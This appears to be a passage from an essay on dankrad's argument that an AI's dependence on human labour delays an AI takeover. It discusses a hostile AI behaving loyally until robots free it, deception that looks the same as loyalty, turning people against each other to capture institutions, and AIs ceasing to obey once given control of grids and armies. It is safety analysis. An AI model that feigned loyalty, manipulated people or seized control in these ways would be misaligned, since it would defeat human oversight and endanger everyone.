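Until robots can do all this, an AI that kills everyone also destroys its own support. dankrad concludes that even a hostile AI would have reasons to cooperate in the meantime, and that researchers could use that time to study it, correct it or shut it down. dankrad also thinks people could delay nanomachines by years if the AI's operators wanted to and other countries gave them a little help.

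### When a delay would not help

Those extra years help only if people can tell that something is wrong. If a hostile AI and a loyal one behave the same way while they depend on people, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even ten years of good behavior are no evidence of loyalty. Researchers would have to find a test on which the two behave differently, or look for signs of hostility inside the system.

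People may also shorten the delay themselves. dankrad's argument was about the technology of 2023 and the following several years, and the post lists developments that could weaken it, such as more adaptable factories, robots that can do most manual work, and further research on nanomachines. Companies have good commercial reasons to pursue all of these. An automated laboratory searching for new medicines is a visible sign that AI is becoming less dependent on people, but most people would welcome it.

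An AI that doesn't care about its own survival has no reason to wait for robots. A delay in inventing new weapons also doesn't protect anyone from existing ones. dankrad accepts that there are probably far easier ways than nanomachines to kill everyone, and that an AI could turn people against each other to gain control of their institutions.

Slow discovery protects people least when they voluntarily hand control to AIs. If a government lets AIs run its power grid, payments and army because they do these jobs better than people, the AIs can stop obeying without inventing anything first.
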